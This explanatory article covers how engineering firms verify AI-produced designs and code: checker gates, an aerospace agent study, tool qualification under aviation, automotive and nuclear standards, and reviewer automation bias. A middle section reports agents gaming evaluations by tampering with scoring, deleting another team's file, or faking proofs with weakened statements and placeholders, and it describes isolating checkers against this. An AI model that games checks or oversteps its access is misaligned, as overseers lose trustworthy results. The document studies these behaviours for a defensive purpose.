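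One pass says nothing about how often Claude would succeed. Confidence in the geometry comes from the gate, and confidence in the gate comes from an earlier test with 32 cases. Tan had stated the expected result for 25 of them and merely recorded what happened in the other seven. The gate met all 25 expectations:

- It accepted the four correct programs, including one that constructed the shape by a different route.
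- It reported a failure for three programs that crashed, ran out of time or produced two files.
- It rejected 15 versions with faulty geometry and three that tried something forbidden, such as using the network.

The faulty versions show what such a test should include. One had a hole 1 mm out of place, another had a stiffener on the wrong side, and another gave dimensions in millimetres instead of metres. In one version, the program printed the correct overall dimensions although it had moved a hole. The gate rejected it because it measures the geometry and does not use what the program prints. This is good evidence of soundness but not proof, because a kind of fault that Tan did not think of might still pass.

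The gate also checks only the properties in its list. Tan judged separately, in person, whether the shape suited the analysis.

### A low stress that did not pass

After the gate, conventional software did the calculations. A finite element result depends on the size of the pieces in the mesh, so engineers repeat the analysis with smaller pieces and check whether the answer stops changing much. Tan used meshes of 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 pieces. A calculated stress could pass only if it was below the yield strength and had changed by no more than 5% between the two finer meshes.

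The spar's flanges are its broad top and bottom strips. Their highest stress under the rule was 246.5 MPa, against a yield strength of 469 MPa. The ratio is 0.526, which looks like plenty of margin. But on the medium mesh, the same stress had been 182.6 MPa:

(246.5 − 182.6) ÷ 246.5 = 25.9%

So the evaluation program did not pass it, and the question went to human judgement. The rule required evidence that the stress figure had stopped rising. An engineer might argue that the stress would have to nearly double again before the metal yielded. That may well be a good argument, but it relies on a judgement about where the figure will stop.

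The same program did pass the spar for buckling, because that result had the required evidence, which the stress result lacked. The spar would buckle at 4.8 times the applied load, compared with the required 1.5 times, and this factor had changed by only about 0.1% between meshes.

A gap in the approved rule caused the 25.9%. Tan had expected an exaggerated stress where the root is clamped, so the rule left out the first 0.20 metres of the flange and reported the peak there separately. In the run, the highest remaining stress was at the other end, at the corner of the tip where the load enters, and nobody had written anything about that region. Tan had approved the rule before the run without noticing the omission, which only came to light through the analysis.

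Afterwards, Tan looked at the stress in the flange without the last 0.20 metres at either end. It had changed only from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa, or about 0.2%. Extending the excluded zone to the tip would have let the flange pass, but Tan left the rule alone because a new version has to be in place before a new run. The stress criteria would have failed even with the change, because the stress in the stiffeners had also moved by 16.4%.

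In this case, the gap made the check too cautious, but a gap can just as easily make a check too lenient. If the rule had excluded both ends from the beginning and one of those peaks had been real, the flange would have passed with a steady 179.7 MPa.

Tan acknowledges the study's limits. One person devised the framework, approved the criteria, reviewed the gate's code and made every human judgement. The workflow ran once, and nobody repeated the stress calculations. The study didn't compare the workflow with doing the work by hand, so it can't show that AI saved any time. It does give a detailed example of a case where a favourable number was not enough for a pass.

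An audit of earlier work on the same spar may be more instructive for firms. Tan applied the framework to 22 items from the records of an April 2026 version of the analysis, made before the controlled run, and found that none was ready. The records described some checks as formal or statistical verification, but on the surviving evidence these were a person's unrecorded decisions. Tan stresses that this doesn't make the old analysis wrong. But a firm that audited its own files this way might find that some of its "automated verification" was only a person glancing at the output.

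### An agent that arranges and tools that compute

The agent at GKN Aerospace worked without a gate like Tan's. In that March 2026 study, DUCTILE, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues sought safety by dividing the work between the agent and verified software. The agent reads the instructions, inspects the input files and writes short scripts to connect the tools, while the verified software does the engineering calculations.

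The task was to prepare loads for the rear structure of a jet engine after a neighbouring part had changed. The engine manufacturer's new delivery differed from the previous one in four ways:

| What was different | What an ordinary script would do |
|---|---|
| The load file was in YAML format instead of JSON | Fail to read the file |
| Forces were in imperial units instead of SI | Finish, with wrong loads |
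| Location names used "right" and "left" instead of "port" and "starboard" | Cause the structural analysis to fail later |
| All forces along one axis needed a factor of 1.04 | Finish, with wrong loads |

Two engineers did the task with the agent. One was used to such systems and handed over the whole job. The agent read the documents and proposed a seven-step plan that dealt with all four differences. The engineer approved the plan and inspected the script and the results at the end. The other engineer had never worked this way and asked for one small step at a time, checking each result before going on. Both produced the same load files.

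All ten further runs passed. For each run, a program compared the final loads with the reference answer, and an AI model judged whether the script had handled the four differences. A company expert reviewed all ten of the AI's judgements and agreed with them.

At 95% confidence, the ten passes support only a success rate above about 74%, which is the rate p at which ten passes in a row would have a 5% chance:

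p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

An agent that fails one time in four would still produce ten clean runs about 5% of the time. By the same calculation, 29 consecutive passes would support a success rate of 90%, and 299 would support 99%. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues compare this approach with aerospace materials qualification, where the strength values designers use also come with a stated confidence. They recommend at least ten runs before deployment, and more where the work is more critical or the agent has more freedom. Ten is low for safety work. They justify it on the grounds that an engineer still reviews every output, so whether ten runs are enough depends on the quality of that review.

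All ten runs repeat one case, so the agent could still fail on a fifth kind of difference. For real use, Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect a firm to build up hundreds of test cases.

The reference answer also has a weakness, because the first engineer produced it with the agent, although the company expert then checked it independently. If the agent made a subtle mistake that the expert overlooked, all ten runs could have repeated the mistake and passed. A reference calculated without the agent would have been stronger evidence.

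Dividing the work between the agent and verified software protects less than it might seem to, because both silent errors are in the agent's part. If the agent's script didn't convert the units, the verified software would correctly process the wrong loads. Engineers therefore need a check at the point where the agent hands data over. The task already included a comparison with the previous analysis, which could serve as one. If a script treated pounds of force as newtons, the loads would appear to drop by more than three-quarters, and an engineer should notice. A missing factor of 1.04 would be much harder to see, so a program should check for it by dividing the processed forces by the original ones.

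Even so, the work is much easier to check this way, because the engineer can read a short script and the firm has already verified the tool's calculations. If the model had calculated the loads itself, the engineer would have only the numbers to read.

### Keeping the checker out of the AI's reach

All of this assumes that the AI can't interfere with the check. An agent that can edit files may be able to edit the acceptance criteria, and recent models sometimes cheat.

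Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. It counts tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Among the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

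*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It warns that a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its surroundings.

None of these scenarios was a stress calculation, so a firm can't use the percentages to predict how many of its reports an AI would falsify. But even 0.8% is one run in 125, and a firm can make thousands of runs a year. Cheating is also harder for a checker to catch than ordinary mistakes. Ordinary mistakes can occur anywhere, so a decent checker catches most of them, but a cheating agent produces work that fails where the checker doesn't look.

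An AI agent can fake a proof with well-known tricks, such as weakening the statement it has to prove, adding a convenient assumption, or leaving a placeholder where the proof should be. Ganguly and colleagues block all three. The agent can't edit the statement, and a separate program performs the final check, regardless of whether the agent reports success. That program allows only approved assumptions and rejects placeholders.

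Tan's gate has similar protections. The AI never saw the checker, which ran in its own process on the finished geometry file. The hashes would have revealed any change to the criteria. However, the AI's program was monitored but not fully isolated from the rest of the computer. A firm should run such programs on a separate machine or in a sealed environment, and store the checker where the AI has no permission to write.

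Keeping a checker out of the AI's reach is different from having someone else write it. Tan notes that it doesn't matter who wrote a checker if somebody has proved it sound. Without such a proof, it helps if the checker and the artefact come from different people or systems, because they are then less likely to contain the same misunderstanding.

How much the AI learns from a rejection also matters. Ganguly and colleagues used more than 300 agents on some of the hardest proofs, and the failed attempts did no harm because the kernel would reject every false proof. Checks on geometry or stress are rarely that reliable. If an AI can resubmit without limit and sees every failed check, it may end up with a design that satisfies only the listed checks. Tan allowed three attempts and would have told the AI only which clauses it had failed.

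The formalization needs the same protection as the checker. An AI that writes both the program and the specification can pass by choosing an easy specification, even without intending to cheat. Ganguly and colleagues had a separate agent write each statement before the proving agent saw it. Tan let AI help draft the acceptance criteria for the spar, but approved and froze them before there were any stress values to fit them to.

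## When must the AI tool itself be qualified?

Checking every artefact takes time, so a firm that trusts a tool will want to drop some of the checks. Safety standards allow this only if the firm formally demonstrates that it can rely on the tool for a stated use, which is called *tool qualification*. Otherwise, somebody must verify every output. For airborne software, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) states that a tool requires qualification when an organization intends to rely on its output without full manual verification.

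On this principle, an engineer who recalculates every rod stress by hand can use any script, including one written by a chatbot, and has to qualify it only if she wants to stop recalculating.

The committee behind the current aviation rules wanted firms to use more tools, as Pothon explains in *DO-330/ED-215* (2013). Automated tools can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, and qualification gives assurance that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual work it replaces.

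### Three criteria and five levels for aircraft

DO-178C is the aviation industry's guidance on airborne software, and DO-330 is its companion on tools. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts them as one way to satisfy American airworthiness regulations. Software gets a level from A to D according to how much harm its failure could do, with Level A for failures that could be catastrophic.

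If a tool replaces or reduces some of the work and nobody verifies its output, the firm applies three criteria:

- **Criterion 1:** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is an example.
- **Criterion 2:** The tool automates a verification step and could miss an error, and the firm also uses its result to justify dropping or reducing a different step.
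- **Criterion 3:** The tool could miss an error, but the firm relies on it only for the step it performs.

Pothon's example of criterion 3 is a program that checks source code against a coding standard, where the firm claims only that the code follows the standard. If a firm used a clean result from a code analyser to justify running fewer tests, criterion 2 would apply.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

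| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that can only miss errors gets a lower qualification level because a miss does no harm unless the software already contains an error. Criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 at software levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several overlapping checks, and dropping one leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake.

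At TQL-5, the firm states what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it in the environment where the firm will use it. At TQL-4, requirements must also describe every function in the tool, including those the firm doesn't use, and evidence must show that the tool meets those requirements. The TQL-1 process resembles the one for the airborne software itself, and its tests must also cover each function of any outside component that the tool relies on.

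Qualification covers a tool in one context of use, so a supplier can't sell a tool that is "qualified" for every use. Pothon notes that suppliers can provide much of the evidence, but the user still has to define the need and test the tool in place. Other industries can also use DO-330 if they define their own criteria and levels.

### Cars, industrial equipment and nuclear plants

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, combines two ratings. *Tool impact* is TI1 if an error in the tool can't introduce or miss a fault in the safety-related product, and TI2 if it can. *Tool error detection* runs from TD1, high confidence that the firm's process will prevent or catch the tool's errors, to TD3, little or no confidence. Together they give a *tool confidence level* (TCL):

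| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A firm can therefore use an unqualified AI to write brake software if it can justify high confidence that later checks will find the AI's errors. In *IEC 61508*, EL-Sayed (2024) lists four ways to qualify a tool at TCL2 or TCL3: showing a history of successful use, testing the tool, evaluating how its supplier developed it, and developing it to a safety standard.

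IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, sorts tools by what their errors could do. A T1 tool, such as a text editor, produces nothing that contributes to the executable code. A T2 tool, such as a static analyser, can fail to reveal a defect but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can put an error into the code. EL-Sayed criticizes the current edition for not scaling its T2 and T3 requirements to the level of safety needed and for not requiring a risk analysis of each tool.

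The draft third edition, expected in early 2027 according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, would consider how well users can detect a tool's errors. EL-Sayed's summary of the draft describes four levels of confidence. For a tool that generates part of the most critical kind of safety function, the firm would need level 1 if its checks catch errors directly in the tool's input or output, level 3 if they catch errors only in data derived from these, and level 4 if it has neither kind of check. Better output checks would therefore reduce how much the firm has to prove about the tool, but at this criticality it would still have to prove something.

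NQA-1, the American nuclear quality-assurance standard, offers a similar choice for design calculations. A firm can verify a program before using it, or verify the results in each application. To verify the program, the firm must show that it solves its equations correctly within stated limits for every parameter, and that the equations suit the physical problem. For the steel rod, a firm could verify a script once for diameters of 10 to 50 mm and loads up to 200 kN. Engineers wouldn't need to repeat the arithmetic within that range, but they would still have to confirm that the load was right.

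Many suppliers of design software have no nuclear quality-assurance programme. American regulations let a firm accept their products through *commercial-grade dedication*. The firm identifies the item's critical characteristics, which are the properties it needs to perform its safety function, and confirms them by testing the item, surveying the supplier's controls, inspecting the work at the supplier's site or examining the item's performance record. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.231 applies this process to purchased design and analysis programs. For a stress-analysis program, critical characteristics would include accurate results over the intended range and a version number that reliably identifies what the firm tested.

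The developers of MOOSE, a simulation framework from Idaho National Laboratory, have chosen to verify the output when AI writes nuclear software. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes how they fit AI agents into the project's existing quality plan, which requires an independent human reviewer to verify software. Agents get narrow tasks with stated expectations, and a person steps in when an output doesn't meet those expectations or the verification results are inconclusive.

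### Three uses of AI at level A

Suppose a firm is developing flight-control software at level A and wants to use a language model. The qualification level depends on which check the firm plans to drop:

| Use | Check the firm drops | Criterion | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts code, and engineers fully review and test it | None | None applies | No qualification |
| AI writes code, and the firm accepts it unreviewed | Review of the code | 1 | TQL-1 |
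| AI judges whether the tests are adequate | Human review of the tests | 3 | TQL-5 |
| AI judges the tests, and the firm also cuts back another check | Human review of the tests and, for example, some code review | 2 | TQL-4 |

To fully verify code that a language model drafts, engineers have to check it against its requirements and the coding standard, test it against the requirements, and show that the tests exercise its structure thoroughly. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that code from language models needs analysis against standards such as MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical software. Firms usually run a program to do this analysis, and if nobody verifies the program's output, the program itself must be qualified at TQL-5. The firm may therefore have to qualify a fairly simple rule checker but not the language model whose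 code it checks.

If the AI also drafts the tests, engineers have to review those as well. Otherwise the firm has dropped a check without noticing, and a different arrangement in the table now applies.

A firm that accepts the code without review must qualify the tool to TQL-1, even if it still runs every test, because it has skipped a check on software that will fly. Suppliers sell code generators qualified at this level. These generators translate a modelling language with defined rules, so the developer can specify the correct output for each construct.

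Checking test adequacy is the easiest use to misclassify. Suppose a reviewer normally confirms that the tests for an altitude limit include values just below, at and just above it. If an AI takes over that review and the firm claims no further benefit from it, TQL-5 applies. If the firm also argues that such well-tested code needs less review, the AI needs TQL-4, even though its output is the same. According to Pothon, a firm that can't obtain the evidence for TQL-4 can qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less for it.

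The qualification level for this use is low because other checks are expected to catch what the tool misses. They are less likely to do so if the tool's model also wrote the code.

### Where a general language model fails to qualify

Suppose the firm tries to qualify a rented language model to write level A code without review. It would start by writing down what it needs the model to do. "Generate correct code for each software requirement" isn't specific enough to test, because it doesn't define "correct" for requirements the firm hasn't written yet.

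The tool's own requirements come next, and they must describe all its functions. A compiler's developer can list these, but a language model's developer trained it on text and never specified most of what it can do. Under DO-330, the model's extra functions, such as writing poems and tax advice, would need analysis to show that they don't interfere with the one the firm wants, but nobody can separate the part of the weights that writes flight-control code from the rest.

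The firm then has to consider bad inputs. Under DO-330, a tool's requirements must identify its failure modes and define how the tool responds, so that it doesn't generate wrong output. A compiler rejects a program with a missing bracket, but a language model accepts any text. If a requirement leaves out the units, the model may well choose some and continue. *Bridging the Gap* describes the typical result as code that is syntactically correct and plausible but has the wrong meaning.

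Testing can't make up for the missing specification. With a rule-based tool, engineers can group inputs that the program handles the same way and test a few from each group. They have no similar basis for assuming that a language model that handles one requirement correctly will also handle a slightly reworded one. The functional safety report ISO/IEC TR 5469 lists both the lack of a prior specification and limited test coverage as problems. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

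The firm would also need evidence from inside the developer's company. Under DO-330, a user can supplement what the supplier of a commercial tool provides, but a user of a rented model usually can't see its training data, its weights or the tests behind its release. With an open-weight model, the firm can examine the weights, but they don't include the requirements and design that TQL-1 calls for.

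An AI tool's qualification might not last long. IEC 61508 requires firms to qualify each new version of a tool, and the FAA expects a change impact analysis whenever a qualified tool or its operating environment changes. With ordinary software, engineers can see which functions an update changed and retest those, but retraining a model can change any of its behaviour, so the firm would have to test everything again.

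*AI-Based Tooling* (Charrier, 2026), a workshop presentation from the embedded-software company Wind River, adds that AI results are probabilistic, while a qualified tool is expected to be deterministic. This is probably the easiest of these problems to fix, since a firm that controls the model and server can already get identical outputs, but identical outputs don't supply the missing requirements.

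TQL-5 is the least unrealistic target because it doesn't need the supplier's development evidence. A firm could freeze an open-weight model, give it one narrow question about the tests and measure how often it misses known gaps in them. But DO-330 sets no acceptable miss rate for such a tool, and Charrier asks whether anyone can estimate an AI tool's false positives and false negatives. Statistical testing could estimate them for a narrow question with known answers.

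### What can be qualified instead

The checker is the most practical tool to qualify. A program that measures hole positions or checks a coding rule has a short specification and a limited range of inputs, and it doesn't change when the firm switches AI models. If a proof checker's result replaces some of the tests on AI-written code, criterion 2 applies and the checker needs TQL-4 at level A. Meeting TQL-4 is demanding, but engineers know how to do it for a small deterministic program. Tan also distinguishes validation evidence from formal qualification. The 32-case test of Tan's geometry gate gave good evidence that the gate worked, but didn't qualify it under DO-330.

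A narrow, fixed model is another possibility. Suppose a small model looks at scanned inspection forms and assigns each to one of six categories. The firm can define the inputs and outputs, freeze the weights and measure errors for each category. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a classification for cases like this:

- **Class I:** existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the AI.
- **Class II:** they are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that close the gap.
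- **Class III:** no known methods achieve the necessary reduction in risk.

The report treats AI used only as a development tool separately from AI inside the product, but its conclusion about class III is the same for both. The form-reading model could plausibly be class II. A general language model whose code nobody checks looks like class III, although the report doesn't classify it. The report also assumes such tools learn only during development, so a model that kept learning from the firm's corrections would fall outside the scheme.

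A firm can also control the process around the AI instead of qualifying the model. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a coding assistant that the automotive supplier AUMOVIO uses on active C and C++ projects. The assistant has separate functions for generating and verifying code, and the process calls for review, a link to a requirement and a check before a developer commits the code. In a pilot, developers used the verification function more than any other, often on code they had written themselves. They did not fully trust its output despite its good scores. Their caution was sensible, because the tool would need to be qualified if its verdict replaced their own review.

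This approach also works better when the AI tool is updated. MOOSE's developers keep records in the code repository that let them use whatever AI version is current to roughly reconstruct how the work was done, so the process doesn't depend on one model staying available.

### What regulators and standards bodies propose

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied the existing principle directly to AI. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". If an organization relies on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The word "may" leaves room for exceptions, and EASA wants each area of aviation to apply its own risk-based filter. The paper sets out an approach,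 so it doesn't settle what would count as evidence for qualifying a language model.

Standards bodies are working on that question. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on safety applications, cites the draft standard ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation standard planned for the end of 2026, mainly concerns learned components inside the product. The draft software part of IEC 61508 on BSI's website uses the same three technology classes as ISO/IEC TR 5469 and refers readers to that report.

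Charrier concludes that firms need a human in the loop until qualification standards change. EASA's paper warns that simply placing one there "is not enough". Both can be right, because the rules require somebody to verify the output, which merely clicking "accept" does not do.

### Is an unqualified AI like an unqualified compiler?

Advocates of AI in safety-critical work can point out that the industry already relies on unqualified tools. Aircraft software teams commonly use unqualified compilers because they test the compiled program, which would reveal most compiler errors. Engineers write requirements in ordinary word processors. The evidence for conventional tools can also be thin. In EL-Sayed's example of a product at the second of four safety levels, the case for the compiler is that the industry regards it highly and the developers have used it successfully on many projects.

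The argument is correct about the rules, and it would be inconsistent to demand qualification for an AI that drafts fully verified code when a compiler doesn't need it. But the same checks may leave very different risks. Suppose tests catch nine errors in ten. If a compiler introduces an error into one program in 10,000 and an AI into one in ten, the share of programs still faulty after testing is one in 100,000 for the compiler and one in 100 for the AI. The compiler was acceptable partly because it rarely failed, although nobody had to prove that it did.

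Verification can also miss an error made before it starts. Under the current IEC 61508, a requirements tool that can't generate code is T1, and EL-Sayed complains that T1 tools need no qualification or risk analysis even when their errors affect safety indirectly. This could matter a great deal for one use of AI that Charrier mentions, inferring the intended function of existing code and writing the missing requirements. If the code has a bug, the AI may describe the bug as a requirement. Tests based on that requirement would then pass, and even perfect verification of the code against the requirements could miss the error.

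Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, gives an example with a requirement for a car's brakes. It comes from the official illustrations for SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, and calls for a car to stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. The deceleration needed is

a = v² / 2d = (27.8 m/s)² ÷ 20 m ≈ 38.6 m/s²

This is about 3.9 times the acceleration of gravity and more than tyres can provide on any road. Ji asked Claude to write a requirement for the brake system that would help satisfy the original one. Claude wrote one using the 38.6 m/s² figure and warned that it was physically impossible. Without that warning, a reviewer who only compared the two requirements would have found that they matched.

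The description of the car gave no source or reasoning for the 10 metres. Ji expects AI tools to give different answers about such a value, with nothing in the record to decide between them. The firm then can't fully verify the output, whatever its process document calls the review, so it can't cite verification as a reason to skip qualifying the tool.

A firm that relies on the exemption should therefore test its checks. It could plant known errors in AI drafts, including errors in requirements and code, and count how many its normal process catches. If reviewers miss many, the firm is relying on a tool it hasn't qualified.

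## What does review by an engineer, or by a second AI, establish?

When a firm has neither a qualified tool nor a program that can check the whole artefact, a person has to read the AI's draft and sign it if they accept it. A client, an inspector or a court can learn from the signature who is responsible for the work, but not whether that person would have noticed an incorrect load.

### What a signature means

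In the United States and Canada, engineers authenticate documents with a professional seal, a stamp that only licensed engineers may use. American licensing law ties the seal to *responsible charge*. The model law written by NCEES, the council of state licensing boards, defines this as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Responsible Charge* goes further. It requires the engineer to take part from conception to completion, and it excludes anyone who only reviews documents after others have prepared them, with no involvement in the design.

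North Carolina's licensing board applies a state rule of this kind to AI in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). Engineers may seal only work they were in charge of, which means they could change or reject it while it was under way and can answer questions about the decisions. According to training slides from NCDOT (2026), the state's transportation department, it is up to engineers to demonstrate this. The board also expects an engineer who uses AI to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

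The guidelines require the engineer to be able to do the calculation without the AI. For the steel hanger rod, that means being able to divide 60 kN by the rod's area. For Tan's wing spar, it means knowing how to build and run the finite element model. An engineer can meet this requirement without repeating the calculation.

Liability stays with the signer and the firm. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) found almost complete agreement on this among 21 interviewees from engineering firms, public clients, insurers, law, technology companies and licensing boards. The institute chose them for their range of views, so their agreement isn't a survey of the profession. The lawyers and insurers among them added that an AI mistake becomes a legal problem when an engineer relies on it without reasonable review. In Britain, HCR Law's *AI and professional negligence* gives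 professionals much the same warning.

### What professional bodies say about AI-assisted work

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), NSPE's ethics board considered a hypothetical case. An environmental engineer had relied on a mentor to review reports. After the mentor retired, the engineer used AI to draft a groundwater report and a set of design plans. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features that local regulations required.

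The board decided that the engineer had kept control of the report, though it objected to missing citations and to uploading client data without permission. But it found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans.

This is hard to reconcile with NSPE's own definition. The AI had also drafted the report, and the definition excludes review after the fact. The board seems to answer that an engineer should direct an AI as they would an intern, by setting constraints, challenging its output and accepting only what they understand. Of the two engineers in the GKN Aerospace study, the one who approved every small step would clearly meet this standard, and the one who approved a seven-step plan and then inspected the script and results probably would too.

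Regulators differ on whether engineers should treat AI like any other tool. Alberta's regulator, APEGA, tells engineers in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) to treat AI results "no differently than results from software, calculators, or lookup tables" and to confirm that they are accurate and appropriate. Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, is stricter. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) says engineers should review a language model's output more closely than other software's because they usually can't inspect the model's internal logic. PEGNL's rule is better because a language model's output, unlike the values in a printed lookup table, can vary between users and hasn't already been checked.

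NSPE's board and PEGNL also differ on disclosure. The board found no general duty to tell the client about AI use unless the contract requires it, although it favours openness when AI contributes substantially. PEGNL requires disclosure whenever AI materially influences a deliverable.

Guidance from three engineering bodies keeps a person responsible for engineering work that uses AI. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) describes sign-off as a personal responsibility that engineers can't delegate to a tool, and treats AI output as preliminary input. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) holds that AI can't be accountable. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* (2026) extends the principle to artificial general intelligence. It says that even if such a system could produce engineering output unaided, nobody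 could rely on that output, because a licensed human has to do all engineering work. This argument is about who may practise engineering, so it would apply equally to an AI that made fewer mistakes than any engineer.

Much of this guidance isn't law. In 2025, NCEES adopted a position statement that calls for independent checks of AI output before anyone uses it. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) and noted that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. Ontario's regulator borrowed its guideline from Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024). An NSPE working group was still studying how AI changes a licensed engineer's obligations when NSPE advertised the October event *AI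 and the Licensed Engineer* (2026).

### Do reviewers find the errors?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, the person accepts something wrong, such as a rod stress of 191 MPa when the load table on the desk is in kips. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem because it was missing from the AI's output, such as a weak connection at the end of the rod. *Complacency*, a related problem, is watching a system less closely because it usually works.

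Researchers knew about automation complacency and automation bias long before language models. Tan cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that both affect experts as well as beginners and that training alone doesn't prevent the errors. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, also cited by Tan, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A fluent justification in a stress report could therefore make an engineer's review worse, unless it leads the engineer to open a source.

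The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI if they thought well of AI or if the correction took extra work. An engineer reviewing a stress report can accept a load with no work, but tracing it to the current table may take several minutes.

These participants were not engineers checking their own projects, which probably matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and were paid to be quick. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Where such experts did show the bias, the evidence was much weaker. *What is Human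 in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on identification tasks. When the AI gave wrong advice on an easy task, the West Point group followed it significantly less often than the public did. So expertise seems to reduce automation bias, even if Parasuraman and Manzey were right that it doesn't remove it.

The closest evidence from software is about people who review with an AI's help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The developers found a larger number of minor issues, but not of serious ones. They saved no time and felt no more confident. The AI's comments had redirected their attention. A stress engineer who receives a list of formatting faults may likewise focus on those instead of the load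 case.

Reviewers may also get worse with time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that a doctor who is nominally in the loop may gradually lose the ability to catch the system's errors. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Implementing AI in structural engineering* raises a similar concern about graduates, and suggests keeping AI design tools from the most junior engineers until they have shown they understand the process themselves.

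No controlled study appears to have measured how many known errors licensed engineers find when they check AI-drafted calculations. This gap is serious because the professional bodies' guidance depends heavily on that check. The ACEC Research Institute found relatively little research of any kind on AI risk in engineering practice. The GKN Aerospace study can't provide a detection rate, because the ten runs the company's expert reviewed were all correct. Any detection rate for engineers, including "nine errors in ten", is therefore still an assumption.

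### How to make a review find more

The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* gives the most practical advice. Engineers should keep the design code open and confirm that the AI's equations are in it, because language models often produce equations that don't exist. They should also run simplified checks on any analysis. (The guidance dates from 2025, and part of its case against AI arithmetic is ChatGPT's own answer about how reliable it is, which is poor evidence.)

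A simplified check works better if the engineer does it before looking at the AI's result. An engineer who has just worked out 191 MPa by hand will question a draft that gives 850, but after reading 850 first, the same engineer may look for reasons why it could be right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly lists slow, deliberate thinking among the possible remedies. PEGNL requires engineers to verify AI output independently "using traditional methods or professional judgment". The "or" is unfortunate because it lets an engineer count a careful read as verification.

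A firm that plants known errors to test its checks can also estimate how many genuine errors remain. Suppose it puts 20 into copies of AI drafts and the reviewer finds 16 of them, along with four genuine errors. The estimated detection rate is

16 ÷ 20 = 80%

If the reviewer finds genuine errors at the same rate, the drafts contained about 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5, and about one remains. But with a sample of only 20, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 56% to 94%, so there could easily be none left, or three. Even finding all 20 would show only that the rate is probably above 86%. As with the test runs at GKN Aerospace, a claim of 90% needs 29 successes and no misses.

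Errors planted to test a reviewer have to resemble the ones AI makes, such as wrong units, an outdated table revision or a clause that doesn't exist. Spelling mistakes are easier to catch and would overstate the reviewer's ability. The reviewer shouldn't know which drafts contain planted errors, and the firm must keep those drafts separate from the real job, or a planted error may get built.

Review techniques don't help when the reviewer has too much to read. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) collects figures on this from software development. When 806 open-source projects adopted an AI coding agent, they initially added nearly four times as many lines of code a month as before, but this increase wore off after two months. In telemetry from more than 10,000 developers, the time spent reviewing each proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used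 AI heavily.

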